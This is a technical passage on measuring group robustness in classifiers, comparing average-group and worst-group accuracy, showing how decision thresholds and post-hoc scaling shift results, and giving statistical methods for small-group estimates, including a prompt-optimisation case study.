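Pan and colleagues study a simplified classifier in which the effect of the spurious attribute can be calculated exactly. Each input has two features, one that depends on the label $y$ and one that depends on the spurious attribute $a$, where $y$ and $a$ are each $\pm 1$. Each feature is a Gaussian vector with mean $\mu$ when its label or attribute is $+1$ and $-\mu$ when it is $-1$, and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is the same in every group. The separability $m=\mu^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu$ measures how far apart the two means are relative to the noise, so the label or attribute is easier to infer from a feature with a larger $m$.

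The classifier adds the two features up with weights. Let $\tau$ be the weight on the spurious feature relative to the weight on the feature of the label, and let $b$ be a constant that favours one class. If $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, the accuracy on a group is

$$\mathrm{Acc}_{(y,a)}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1+y\,a\,\tau\,m_2+y\,b}{\sqrt{m_1+\tau^2 m_2}}\right)$$

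(The version that Pan and colleagues print lacks a factor of $y$ in the first two terms. With $b=0$ it gives error rates instead of accuracies for the class $y=-1$.)

The product $ya$ is $+1$ in groups where the attribute points to the right label and $-1$ where it misleads. The spurious feature therefore pushes the score in the right direction in the first kind of group and in the wrong direction in the second. With both separabilities equal to 2, which Pan and colleagues describe as moderate, and $b=0$, the formula gives these accuracies in per cent:

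| Relative weight $\tau$ | Groups where the attribute helps | Groups where it misleads | AGA | WGA | Accuracy if it helps in 95% of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.1 |
| 0.1 | 93.9 | 89.7 | 91.8 | 89.7 | 93.7 |
| 0.5 | 97.1 | 73.6 | 85.4 | 73.6 | 95.9 |
| 1 | 97.7 | 50.0 | 73.9 | 50.0 | 95.3 |

The last column shows why ordinary training gives the spurious feature some weight. If the two classes are equally common and the attribute helps on 95% of the examples in each, training accuracy is highest at a weight of about 0.55. A model with that weight classifies 96.0% of the training mix correctly, with an AGA of 84% and a WGA of 71%.

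AGA and WGA both decrease down the table, and this holds for any separabilities as long as $b=0$. Raising $\tau$ always lowers accuracy in the groups where the attribute misleads. In the groups where it helps, accuracy rises by a smaller amount, and beyond $\tau=1$ it falls too, because the spurious feature adds noise as well as signal. The minimum and the sum therefore both fall, so the two criteria rank all classifiers of this kind in the same order.

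WGA is more sensitive to $\tau$ than AGA, though. Raising $\tau$ from 0 to 0.1 lowers WGA by 2.4 points but AGA by only 0.3, because the groups' gains and losses almost cancel in the mean when this weight is small. This difference matters for Pan and colleagues' main claim that training data need not be balanced. They calculated the AGA of the best linear classifier for each of 117,649 mixtures of the four groups. Balanced data gave 92.1%, and a tenth of all the mixtures gave 91.8% or more. A classifier with an AGA of 91.8% may still have a WGA more than two points below the best.

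They used average-group accuracy (AGA) for this analysis because it changes smoothly with the training mixture, whereas worst-group accuracy (WGA) has a kink wherever a different group becomes the worst. To test whether improving AGA also improves WGA, they started from three unbalanced mixtures on each of four datasets and added and removed training examples in the direction that should raise AGA fastest. In all 12 cases, this led to a higher WGA after 15 steps than moving straight towards balanced data. On one of the mixtures, they also followed the direction that should raise WGA fastest, with no detectable difference in the result. WGA reached 84.3%, against 83.9% for the AGA direction, with standard deviations over three runs of 1.6 and 1.0 points.

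Pan and colleagues also plot average-group accuracy (AGA) against worst-group accuracy (WGA) and find a positive correlation. They conclude that maximising AGA can raise WGA without an explicit trade-off, but concede that a general theoretical connection "remains open".

The correlation holds across a much wider range of training methods. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models for their benchmark, SubpopBench, with 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. In their scatter plots, AGA rises roughly linearly with WGA on one dataset after another, and so does the mean of the class accuracies. (Worst-case precision, by contrast, tends to fall as WGA rises.)

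This correlation is partly arithmetic, because the worst group's accuracy is one of the terms in AGA and carries a large weight when there are only two or four groups. A correlation over thousands of models is also weak evidence about the best few, which may differ by a point or less on AGA. In Pan and colleagues' resampling results, the original data gave an AGA of 76.6% and a WGA of 37.6%. Oversampling the smaller groups until all groups were the same size raised AGA by 0.2 points and lowered WGA by 1 point. These differences are small enough to be noise, but rankings often depend on differences of this size.

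### One threshold, two optima

In the Gaussian model, every group has the same spread of scores. If the spreads differ, the two criteria can select different classifiers even without a spurious attribute.

Take a classifier that gives each example a score and answers "positive" when the score is above a threshold $t$. There are two groups, one for each class. The scores of the negative group follow $N(-1,1)$, a normal distribution with mean $-1$ and standard deviation 1. Those of the positive group follow $N(1,2^2)$, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The accuracies are

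$$\mathrm{Acc}_{-}=\Phi(t+1),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{+}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)$$

Increasing the threshold raises accuracy on the negative group and lowers it on the positive group, so worst-group accuracy is highest where the two are equal. This requires $t+1=(1-t)/2$, or $t=-1/3$, which gives both groups an accuracy of 74.8%.

AGA keeps rising beyond that point. The rate at which each accuracy changes is the height of that group's score distribution at the threshold. At $t=-1/3$ the negative group's distribution is twice as high as the positive group's, so a small increase in the threshold gains two points on the negative group for each point lost on the positive. AGA stops rising where the heights are equal:

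$$\varphi(t+1)=\tfrac12\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{1-t}{2}\right)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 3t^2+10t+3=8\ln 2\quad\Longrightarrow\quad t\approx 0.24$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. The negative group is now at 89.2% and the positive group at 64.8%. Compared with the other threshold, AGA is 2.3 points higher and WGA is 9.9 points lower.

Medical statisticians face the same choice when they set the cutoff for a diagnostic test. They call the two accuracies specificity (for the negative group) and sensitivity (for the positive). *Impact of Methodological Assumptions and Covariates on the Cutoff Estimation* lists several rules for choosing the cutoff. The oldest and one of the most widely used is Youden's index, which maximises the sum of sensitivity and specificity. In this example it gives the AGA threshold, because AGA is half that sum. Two other rules on the list give thresholds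 between the AGA and WGA optima:

| Rule for the threshold | Threshold | Negative group | Positive group | AGA | WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest WGA | −0.33 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 | 74.8 |
| Smallest distance from perfect sensitivity and specificity | −0.11 | 81.4 | 71.0 | 76.2 | 71.0 |
| Highest product of the two | 0.07 | 85.7 | 68.0 | 76.8 | 68.0 |
| Highest AGA (Youden's index) | 0.24 | 89.2 | 64.8 | 77.0 | 64.8 |

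The scores are identical in all four rows, so no row reflects more learning about the task than another. The thresholds differ only because the two groups have unequal spread. If both groups had a standard deviation of 1, all four rules would put the threshold at zero.

Training on different data can move the decision boundary in a similar way. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* shows this in theory for linear classifiers trained on heavy-tailed data, which have many extreme examples. Discarding examples to balance the groups restores the classifier's symmetry and improves worst-group accuracy, even though the training set is smaller.

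### Rescaling the outputs of a finished model

If moving a threshold can change WGA by ten points, some of the gain from debiased training may amount to no more than that. Seo and Han, in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, measured how much. Their method needs a finished model and a validation set with group labels:

1. For each validation example, take the model's score for every class.
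2. Multiply the score of each class $c$ by a factor $s_c$, and answer with the class whose scaled score is highest.
3. Repeat this for a wide range of factors, recording the average accuracy, AGA and WGA each time.
4. Keep the factors that give the highest value of whichever accuracy is the target, and apply them unchanged to the test set.

Scaling doesn't change the network's weights. With two classes, only the ratio of the factors matters, and scaling is the same as moving the decision threshold. For example, if a model estimates the probability that a person in a photograph is blond, making the factor for "blond" four times the other lowers the threshold for predicting "blond" from 50% to 20%. With more classes, Seo and Han search for the factors one class at a time.

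Each setting of the scaling factors gives one pair of average accuracy and WGA. Plotted together, these pairs form a curve of the trade-offs the model can reach without further training, and the unscaled model is one point on it. Plotting AGA in place of WGA gives a second curve.

To summarize the curve in one number, Seo and Han define robust coverage. For each level $c$ between 0 and 1, they take the highest WGA (or AGA) among the settings whose average accuracy is at least $c$, and then average over all levels:

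$$\text{Robust coverage}=\int_0^1 \max_{s}\bigl\{\mathrm{RA}^{s}\;:\;\mathrm{AA}^{s}\ge c\bigr\}\,dc$$

Here $\mathrm{AA}^s$ is the average accuracy with factors $s$, and $\mathrm{RA}^s$ is WGA or AGA. The score is the area under the upper edge of the curve. A model scores well if it can reach a high WGA without losing much average accuracy.

Worst-group coverage has two weaknesses. First, most of the area comes from average-accuracy requirements too low to exclude anything of interest, where the height is the best WGA on the curve. The trade-off itself occurs in the last few points of average accuracy, so differences in it have little effect on the area. Second, the area seems to assume that the best factors are known in advance. For ERM on CelebA, the worst-group coverage is 83.0%, which requires a WGA of about 86% somewhere on the curve, but the factors chosen on validation data gave a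 WGA of only 82.8% on the test set.

The accuracies themselves are easier to interpret, so the next table compares them for ERM, the same ERM models after scaling, and unscaled Group DRO. All figures are means over three runs. The last column shows the share of Group DRO's gain over ERM that scaling alone reproduces.

| Dataset and criterion | ERM | ERM, scaled | Group DRO | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
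| CelebA, WGA | 34.5 | 82.8 | 88.4 | 90% |
| CelebA, AGA | 77.7 | 91.2 | 92.0 | 94% |
| CivilComments, WGA | 54.5 | 65.5 | 67.7 | 83% |
| CivilComments, AGA | 75.0 | 78.6 | 78.4 | all of it |
| Waterbirds, WGA | 76.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 | 45% |
| Waterbirds, AGA | 89.4 | 89.8 | 92.5 | 13% |

Seo and Han chose the factors separately for each criterion, so the scaled WGA and AGA of a dataset may come from different settings. The shares are approximate because the WGA of unscaled ERM varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 6.1 points on CelebA and 6.8 on CivilComments. On a fourth dataset, the satellite images from WILDS, there was no gain to reproduce, since group DRO had a WGA of 33.7% and ERM 34.5%.

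Scaling recovers most of the gain on CelebA and CivilComments but less than half on Waterbirds, probably because the weak groups are distributed differently across classes. Lowering the threshold for a class helps every group in that class and hurts every group in the other, which works well when the weak groups all belong to one class. In CelebA, the smallest group is blond men, and lowering the threshold for "blond" corrects a model that predicts it too rarely. In Waterbirds, the background misleads the model in both classes, so a threshold that raises accuracy on waterbirds on land lowers it on landbirds on water. In the extreme case, the Gaussian model with $\tau=0.5$, the two weak groups are in opposite classes and both have 73.6% accuracy, so any shift of a shared threshold lowers accuracy on one of them.

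The two criteria can also rank methods differently on Waterbirds. In these experiments, subsampling the groups to equal size gave a WGA ten points higher than ERM's but an AGA 1.2 points lower.

### Telling a better model from a different operating point

A model's operating point is the threshold or set of scaling factors it uses. Changing it can produce a real gain, as in CelebA, where a scaled ERM model is far more accurate on the worst group than an unscaled one. But such a gain doesn't require debiased training, and it isn't evidence that a network has learned better features. Comparing two models at the operating points their training happened to produce mixes the effect of the operating point with the effect of the features.

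The mixing can also make a method look worse than it is. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) includes a method that adjusts a finished model's thresholds to optimize balanced accuracy, alongside models that keep their default thresholds. With groups defined by combinations of demographic attributes, the method lost an average of 13.3 points of worst-group accuracy, but only 3.2 points when the accuracy within each group was the mean of the accuracies on positive and negative examples. That measure is less sensitive to the threshold but still depends on it. In the threshold example above, it is the same as AGA and varies from 74.8% to 77.0%.

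A more direct remedy is to bring the models to the same operating point before comparing them. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, did this for methods that aim to equalize error rates between demographic groups. They start with a model trained with a fairness method and reset its threshold in each group to maximize overall accuracy, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call unprocessing, shows how accurate the model's scores are without the fairness constraint. They then choose new thresholds that give every model the same difference in error rates between groups, and compare the models' accuracies.

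For each of five prediction tasks built from US census data, researchers in one study trained 1,000 models with 20 methods, some designed for fairness and some not. They picked the single model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing and adjusted only its thresholds. At every level of inequality in error rates, this model matched or beat all the others. The apparent advantages of more elaborate methods had come from comparing models that had different base accuracies or met the fairness requirement to different degrees.

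This result may not carry over to spurious correlations in images. Cruz and Hardt used only tabular data, where standard methods probably give scores close to the best possible, and theory predicts that adjusting thresholds works well with such scores. An ERM network trained on Waterbirds has scores suited to training data in which the background nearly always predicts the label. Cruz and Hardt also set a separate threshold for each demographic group, which requires knowing each person's group at prediction time.

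Even if the result does not hold elsewhere, an evaluator can still scale both models on the same validation data for the same criterion and then compare them on the test set. Seo and Han report results that allow this comparison for several methods. On CelebA, JTT had an unscaled WGA of 75.1%, 41 points above ERM. After scaling, their WGAs were nearly equal, at 82.9% and 82.8%, and ERM had the higher AGA by 3.6 points. JTT's large lead before scaling came from its operating point, and it was the slightly worse model. Reweighting the classes during training raised WGA to 70.6%, but Seo and Han found that this result was also just one point on the ERM model's curve.

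Group DRO keeps more of its advantage when both models are scaled. Its lead over ERM in worst-group accuracy shrinks from 53.9 to 6.9 points on CelebA and from 13.2 to 3.3 on CivilComments, but only from 11.7 to 7.5 on Waterbirds. A shared threshold cannot explain the remaining lead, which on Waterbirds is most of the original.

Comparing only the best WGA of each model can still hide a loss in average accuracy, so it helps to compare the curves as well. If the debiased model has the higher WGA at every average accuracy the evaluator would accept, it is the better model. If its result lies on the ERM curve, debiased training has only moved the operating point. If the curves cross, neither model is better in general, and the choice depends on how much average accuracy the evaluator will give up to improve WGA.

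#### Thresholds that depend on the group

A separate threshold for each background can correct failures in both classes at once. In the Gaussian model with $\tau=0.5$, the right pair of thresholds gives all four groups 89.7% accuracy, whereas a shared threshold left two of them at 73.6%. A classifier that ignores the spurious feature reaches 92.1%. No threshold can recover the remaining 2.4 points, because the spurious feature adds noise to the scores.

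Seo and Han tried a similar method that does not use the attribute at test time. They sorted the validation examples into 20 clusters by their features in the network, chose factors for each cluster, and scaled each test example by the factors of its nearest cluster. This raised the WGA of ERM on Waterbirds from 76.3% to 89.3%, slightly above unscaled Group DRO. Group DRO with the same scaling reached 90.8%, so its lead over ERM shrank to 1.5 points. Most of the gap between the two on Waterbirds therefore seems to come from how they use their features, not from whether those features contain the needed information.

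Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, report a parallel result for prediction sets, where the classifier gives a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time. With one threshold for all groups, the sets from an ordinary model contained the right label for 89% of Waterbirds images but only 51% of waterbirds on land, the worst group. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, the choice of training method changed worst-group coverage by up to 35.8 points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points when each group had its own.

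High coverage does not imply high accuracy, however, because a set that contains both labels always covers the right one but gives the user no information. Separate thresholds also bring each group's coverage close to 90% by design, so the quality of a model shows in the size of its sets instead. With these thresholds, the best debiased method gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM did in five of the six combinations where Octadion and colleagues could compare them, though they regard this only as a tendency.

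#### Retraining the last layer

DFR does more than move a threshold but less than train a new network. In the Gaussian model, it could change $\tau$ as well as $b$. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, asked why retraining the last layer on held-out data improves WGA, sometimes even when those data are not balanced. They first suspected that held-out data help because the network has not already fitted them, but their experiments did not support this.

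Group balance explained the gain. Retraining did not improve on ERM when the held-out data had the same group proportions as the training data, but WGA rose sharply when the held-out data was better balanced. To isolate the effect of retraining, Hill and colleagues gave both methods the same amount of data and the same group proportions. The WGA of retrained models then closely tracked that of ERM models, with a correlation above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. A comparison between DFR on balanced data and ERM on the original mix therefore mainly measures the effect of balancing.

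## Measuring both accuracies when groups are small

A group's measured accuracy is an estimate that would vary somewhat across test sets of the same size from the same source, and would likely vary more for smaller groups. This noise makes measured AGA less precise but leaves it correct on average. It makes measured WGA both less precise and too low on average, because the lowest of several noisy estimates tends to be one that chance has pushed down.

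### The standard error of each accuracy

Let $p_g$ be the classifier's true accuracy on group $g$, and suppose the test set has $m_g$ independent examples of that group. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the measured accuracy over repeated test sets, is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{Acc}_g)=\sqrt{\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{m_g}}$$

If a group's true accuracy is 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 8.0 percentage points with 25 examples, 5.7 with 50, 2.8 with 200 and 1.3 with 1,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. Some published comparisons tune on validation sets with only two images in each minority group, where the standard error would be 28 points.

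The groups contain different examples, so their errors are independent and partly cancel in the mean:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\mathrm{AGA})=\frac{1}{|G|}\sqrt{\sum_g\frac{p_g(1-p_g)}{m_g}}$$

For four groups with 50 examples each and a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of average-group accuracy (AGA) is 2.8 points, half that of a single group's accuracy. If three of the groups have 1,000 examples each and the fourth has 50, the standard error of AGA falls to 1.5 points, but the small group accounts for 87% of the variance.

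Groups shrink quickly when several attributes define them. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, describe an evaluation set of 5,000 diabetes patients divided into 32 groups by gender, age and ethnicity. Nearly half of the groups have fewer than 25 patients, and only six patients are Hispanic women over 80. Herlihy and colleagues fit a regression that predicts a group's performance from its attributes and their combinations, so the estimate for a small group also uses data from groups that share its age band or ethnicity. A penalty shrinks differences that the data support only weakly. In their experiments, this method made estimates for small groups considerably more accurate. It could also hide a small group on which the model really does perform much worse than on similar groups, which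 is the kind of failure evaluators use WGA to find.

### Why the measured minimum is too low

Suppose a classifier has a true accuracy of 80% on each of four groups, and the test set has 50 images of each. It might classify 42, 40, 37 and 41 images correctly, which is 84%, 80%, 74% and 82%. The measured AGA is 80%, the true value, but the measured WGA is 74%.

Measured worst-group accuracy (WGA) is, on average, at or below the true WGA. In any sample, it is no higher than the measured accuracy of the group that is truly the worst, and that group's measured accuracy equals its true accuracy on average. The average measured WGA is strictly below the true WGA if another group sometimes has the lowest measured accuracy.

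When $K$ groups have the same true accuracy $p$ and the same standard error $\sigma$, and their errors are roughly normal, the expected WGA is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{WGA}]\approx p-c_K\,\sigma$$

where $c_K$ is how far the lowest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution falls below zero on average. Octadion and colleagues give values of 0.564 for two groups, 1.029 for four and 1.163 for five. In the example, the expected WGA is $80-1.029\times5.66$, or about 74%. The measured WGA also varies more than AGA, with a standard deviation of about 4.0 points against 2.8.

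The bias grows with the number of groups, especially if a fixed set of test images is divided among them. In the next table, every group has a true accuracy of 80%.

| Number of groups | Expected WGA, 50 images per group | SE of AGA, 50 images per group | Expected WGA, 800 images in total | SE of AGA, 800 images in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76.8 | 4.0 | 78.9 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 74.2 | 2.8 | 77.1 | 1.4 |
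| 8 | 71.9 | 2.0 | 74.3 | 1.4 |
| 16 | 70.0 | 1.4 | 70.0 | 1.4 |

Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025), in *Stylized Meta-Album*, built image datasets with up to 400 groups each and warned that WGA falls as the number of groups grows. Their formula replaces $c_K$ by $\sqrt{2\ln K}$, an approximation for large numbers of groups. With four groups it gives an expected WGA of 70.6%, so it overstates the bias there. They add that part of the fall in WGA is real, because with more groups, at least one is more likely to be truly hard to classify. To reduce the noise, they propose averaging the three lowest group accuracies.

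The bias nearly disappears when one group is clearly the worst. The invented classifier from the first section had true accuracies of 99%, 80%, 60% and 95%. With 50 test images per group, the 60% group would almost always have the lowest measured accuracy, and the expected WGA would be within a tenth of a point of 60%. The standard error of the measured WGA would still be 6.9 points.

An evaluator with small test groups will therefore tend to underestimate a method that equalizes accuracy across groups. If debiased training gave the invented classifier 80% accuracy on every group, its true WGA would rise by 20 points, but its expected measured WGA would rise by only 14, from 60% to 74%.

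Experiments on prediction sets by Octadion and colleagues show that the worst group changes more often between evaluations when the groups are levelled. Coverage, the share of sets that contain the right label, is a proportion, so it has the same kind of noise as accuracy. When an ERM model used one threshold for all groups on Waterbirds, waterbirds on land had the lowest coverage in 85% to 100% of evaluations, depending on the network. With a separate threshold for each group, no group had the lowest coverage in more than 41% of evaluations on either Waterbirds or CelebA, compared with the 25% expected if all four groups were equally likely to be worst.

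With these separate thresholds, coverage averaged 90.2% over the groups, close to the 90% target, but the worst group averaged only 87.3%. Octadion and colleagues used their own group sizes to simulate thresholds that meet the target exactly in expectation. The simulated worst-group coverage was 87.0% on Waterbirds and 88.5% on CelebA, within half a point of the observed values. Almost all of the shortfall therefore came from small samples and from taking the minimum over groups.

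Some benchmarks may have no meaningful worst group. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found that the group accuracies of an ERM model barely differ on ImageNetBG, a dataset that varies the backgrounds of everyday images. On such data, noise can easily determine which group has the lowest accuracy.

### The measured gap is too large

The noise that lowers WGA also inflates measures of disparity. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six such measures, including the difference between the highest and lowest group and the variance across groups. They simulated 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups. Every measure was too high on average, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem to treat 40 language groups less equally than 15 age groups only because there are more language groups.

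The gap between AGA and WGA has the same problem. In the example with four equally accurate groups, the true gap is zero, but the expected measured gap is almost 6 points.

For the variance, Lum and colleagues derived the size of the error. If $s^2$ is the variance of the measured group accuracies and $\sigma_g$ is the standard error of each, then

$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\text{true variance}+\frac{1}{K}\sum_g\sigma_g^2$$

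The correction subtracts an estimate of the variance due to sampling noise and replaces a negative result with zero. The measured accuracies of 84%, 80%, 74% and 82% have a variance of 18.7 squared percentage points. Sampling noise alone would produce about 31.7, so the corrected variance is zero, which is the true value in this example.

A confidence interval for the variance needs a second correction. A common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the test examples, with replacement, and recalculates the measure. Each resample adds noise to measurements that are already noisy. For a measured proportion $\hat p$ in a group of size $m$, the double-corrected version therefore subtracts the average over groups of

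$$\frac{2\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}-\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m^2}$$

from the variance of each resample, with $\hat p$ taken from that resample. Lum and colleagues tested this on 100 groups of 50 people, with true accuracies spread evenly from 10% to 90%. Intervals that should have contained the true variance 95% of the time did so 15.4% of the time without correction, 67.6% with the single correction and 94.9% with the double correction. When all the groups were equally accurate, the first two kinds of interval *never* contained the true variance.

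The choice of interval can change an audit's conclusion. In uncorrected intervals for a model that predicts income from census data, the true positive rate appeared to differ between age groups and between racial groups, but the double-corrected intervals included a difference of zero.

Worst-group accuracy has no equally simple correction. Taking the minimum of the measured group accuracies introduces a bias that depends on how far apart the true accuracies are, which an evaluator does not know.

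### Building an interval for worst-group accuracy

An interval for WGA can start from intervals for the single groups. Sutariya and Petersen (2025), in *meval*, a statistical toolbox for medical imaging, use the Wilson score interval for accuracy:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2m}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m}+\dfrac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{m}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured accuracy, $m$ is the number of examples, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 37 right out of 50, the Wilson interval runs from 60.4% to 84.1%. The simpler interval, $\hat p$ plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is unreliable near 100%. If a model gets all 50 images right, the estimated standard error is zero, so the simple interval has no width, while the Wilson interval runs from 92.9% to 100%.

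The interval for the group with the lowest measured accuracy is not a valid interval for WGA, because the group was chosen using the same data. A safe method is to widen every group's interval so that all of them are likely to contain the true accuracies. With four groups, using 98.75% intervals ($z\approx2.50$) keeps the probability that at least one doesn't to about 5%. If they all do, the true WGA lies between the lowest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits. In the example, this range is 56.5% to 86.2%. The same 200 images give a 95% interval for AGA of about 74.5% to 85.5%, which is little more than a third as wide.

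A bootstrap often gives a narrower interval for WGA, but it has to let the worst group change:

1. Within each group, draw as many test examples as the group has, with replacement.
2. Calculate all the group accuracies and take the lowest, whichever group it belongs to.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, recording the lowest accuracy and its group.
4. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the recorded accuracies as the limits.

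The groups recorded as lowest in each resample also show how stable the worst group is. This interval is reasonable if one group is nearly always lowest. If several groups are close, it tends to lie too low, because the lowest measured accuracy is already too low and taking the minimum again in each resample lowers it further.

Sachs, Gabriel and Fay (2024), in *Improved small-sample inference for functions of parameters in the k-sample multinomial problem*, found that bootstrap intervals for the largest of several probabilities can fail severely. When three probabilities were equal, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in at most 8.2% of simulations, compared with 96.7% when the probabilities were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The failure should be less extreme for worst-group accuracy, because the three probabilities must sum to one and group accuracies need not.

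Sachs and colleagues also reanalysed a trial of peanut consumption in infancy, where one bound on the treatment effect was the lowest of eight estimates. Among girls, two of the eight tied for lowest. The bootstrap interval for that bound ran from −41 to −1 percentage points, but their exact method gave −59 to +34. The exact method tests each candidate value against every combination of probabilities compatible with it, and their software handles only about 60 observations in total. For larger test sets with closely matched groups, the widened single-group intervals are safer than the bootstrap.

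An evaluator can also use one half of the test set to pick the group with the lowest accuracy, then measure that group's accuracy on the other half. This gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen group's accuracy, but that group may not be the true worst group. As an estimate of WGA, the result is therefore too high on average, whereas the usual estimate, the lowest measured group accuracy, is too low on average.

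A bootstrap comparison of two models should score both on the same resamples. Images that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, so part of the noise cancels in the difference. Testing the difference separately in each group requires a correction for multiple comparisons, such as Holm's method, which compares the smallest of $K$ p-values with $0.05/K$, the next smallest with $0.05/(K-1)$, and so on until a p-value exceeds its threshold. Sutariya and Petersen warn against choosing which groups to test after seeing the results, because correcting only for the tests that were run does not account for the comparisons that guided the choice.

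### Variation between training runs

An interval calculated from one model's predictions does not account for variation between runs of the same training method. Each run depends on a random seed, which determines details including the initial weights and the order of the examples. Researchers usually train with several seeds and report the mean and spread, but they test every model on the same images, so more seeds cannot remove the error that comes from having only 50 test images of a group.

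Octadion and colleagues report the two sources of variation separately. When each group had its own threshold, the standard deviation of worst-group coverage was 0.1 to 0.6 points between training seeds and 1.1 to 3.6 points between random splits of the evaluation images into halves for setting thresholds and testing. ERM's standard deviation between seeds was zero because the algorithm that fitted its last layer does not use the seed, but its coverage on new images was still uncertain.

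Those experiments retrained only the last layer. When Octadion and colleagues trained the whole network by ERM on Waterbirds, the standard deviation between seeds was 4.8 points with a shared threshold. They combine the variation from seeds and splits in one interval by resampling the seeds first, then the splits within each seed.

The figure after a ± sign can be a standard deviation, a standard error or half of a confidence interval, so readers need to check which it is. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* lists the method CVaR DRO at 73.1 ± 7.1% for the worst group and 90.7 ± 0.7% on average on Waterbirds. A spread calculated from several runs on one test set leaves out the error those runs share.

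The order of averaging also matters. Suppose a method is trained with two seeds, and each model gets 60% on one group and 80% on the other, but the weaker group differs between seeds. Taking the minimum for each seed and then averaging gives a WGA of 60%. Averaging each group over the seeds and then taking the minimum gives 70%. The first figure measures how well a single deployed model would do on its worst group, while the second shows whether the method is consistently weak on the same group.

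*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), a study of how well language models serve groups with different preferences, finds the worst group for each of 50 seeds on each of 100 data splits before averaging. Because the splits overlap, treating the 5,000 results as independent would make the confidence interval far too narrow. The study therefore uses the Nadeau–Bengio correction, which increases the standard error to allow for the overlap.

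### Inflated and deflated gains in prompt optimisation

An evaluator who compares many models selects twice, first taking each model's lowest group accuracy and then reporting the model with the best result. Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured how both selections affect claims about prompt optimisation, in which a program searches for better instructions for a language model. Prompt optimisation leaves the model's weights unchanged, but its evaluation has the same form as a comparison of debiasing methods.

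They used Gemma 3 12B on three tasks: detecting toxic comments in CivilComments, with eight identities as groups; detecting contradictions in MultiNLI, with ten genres as groups; and detecting toxic comments in six languages. Every group in a test set had the same number of examples of each label, either 200 or 250. They measured each group's balanced accuracy (the mean of its accuracies on the two labels), and WGA here is the lowest of these.

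Each task had a starting prompt and a pool of alternatives. Most came from optimisation programs, and 11 were one-line edits that changed only how readily the model should answer "toxic" or "contradiction". Marchenko and Somov compared each alternative with the starting prompt on the same examples, using 4,000 bootstrap resamples and Holm's correction.

To find the gain expected by chance, they subtracted each prompt's observed gain from its gains in the resamples. This simulates a pool in which no prompt is better than the starting one. They then averaged the largest adjusted gain from each resample to estimate what the best of $N$ prompts would gain through noise alone.

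| | CivilComments | MultiNLI | Toxicity in six languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts compared | 36 | 33 | 20 |
| Best gain in WGA, in points | 1.9 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Gain expected by chance from the best prompt | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Probability of such a gain by chance | 74% | 1.4% | 13% |
| Significant gains in WGA | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Significant gains in balanced accuracy without groups | 0 | 15 | 0 |
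| Resamples in which the measured worst group stayed the worst | 47% | 91% | 93% |

On CivilComments, the best gain was 1.9 points, smaller than chance alone would produce on average. Reporting only the winning prompt would have presented this noise as an improvement. There were no significant gains on the ungrouped measure either, so dividing the data into groups had not hidden a general improvement.

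Taking a minimum increases this inflation. On all three tasks, the gain expected by chance was about three times as large for WGA as for balanced accuracy without groups. An unstable worst group increases it further. For the same number of prompts, the gain expected by chance was about twice as large on CivilComments as on MultiNLI, although the intervals were only about a quarter wider.

On MultiNLI, most of the gains detected with the ungrouped measure went undetected with the minimum across genres. To check whether the genres themselves were the cause, Marchenko and Somov divided the same examples into random groups. Without groups, 17 of the 22 optimised prompts were significantly better than the starting prompt. With ten random groups, typically none were, because the smaller groups made the intervals too wide. The average size of the differences had not changed.

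WGA can also understate a real gain when the worst group changes. A prompt's gain in WGA can't exceed its gain on the initially worst group, because the new minimum is at most that group's new accuracy. In the six-language task, one prompt raised balanced accuracy on Amharic, the worst language, from 72.1% to 78.2%. German fell from 77.7% to 74.5%, a drop that could be noise, and became the new minimum. The 6.1-point gain on Amharic was significant, but the resulting 2.4-point gain in WGA was not. A second prompt gained 5.5 points on Amharic and 3.4 in WGA, so the two measures ranked the prompts differently.

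On Amharic, the prompt detected 85% of the toxic comments and the best one-line edit detected 76%, with almost the same rate of false alarms, so the gain was more than a change of threshold. By contrast, one optimised prompt on CivilComments raised accuracy on harmless comments that mention Black people by 22 points but cut accuracy on the toxic ones from 82.4% to 60.8%. Balanced accuracy for that identity rose by only 0.2 points. If each combination of identity and label is its own group, as in WILDS, the 22-point gain can look like a large improvement in the worst group.

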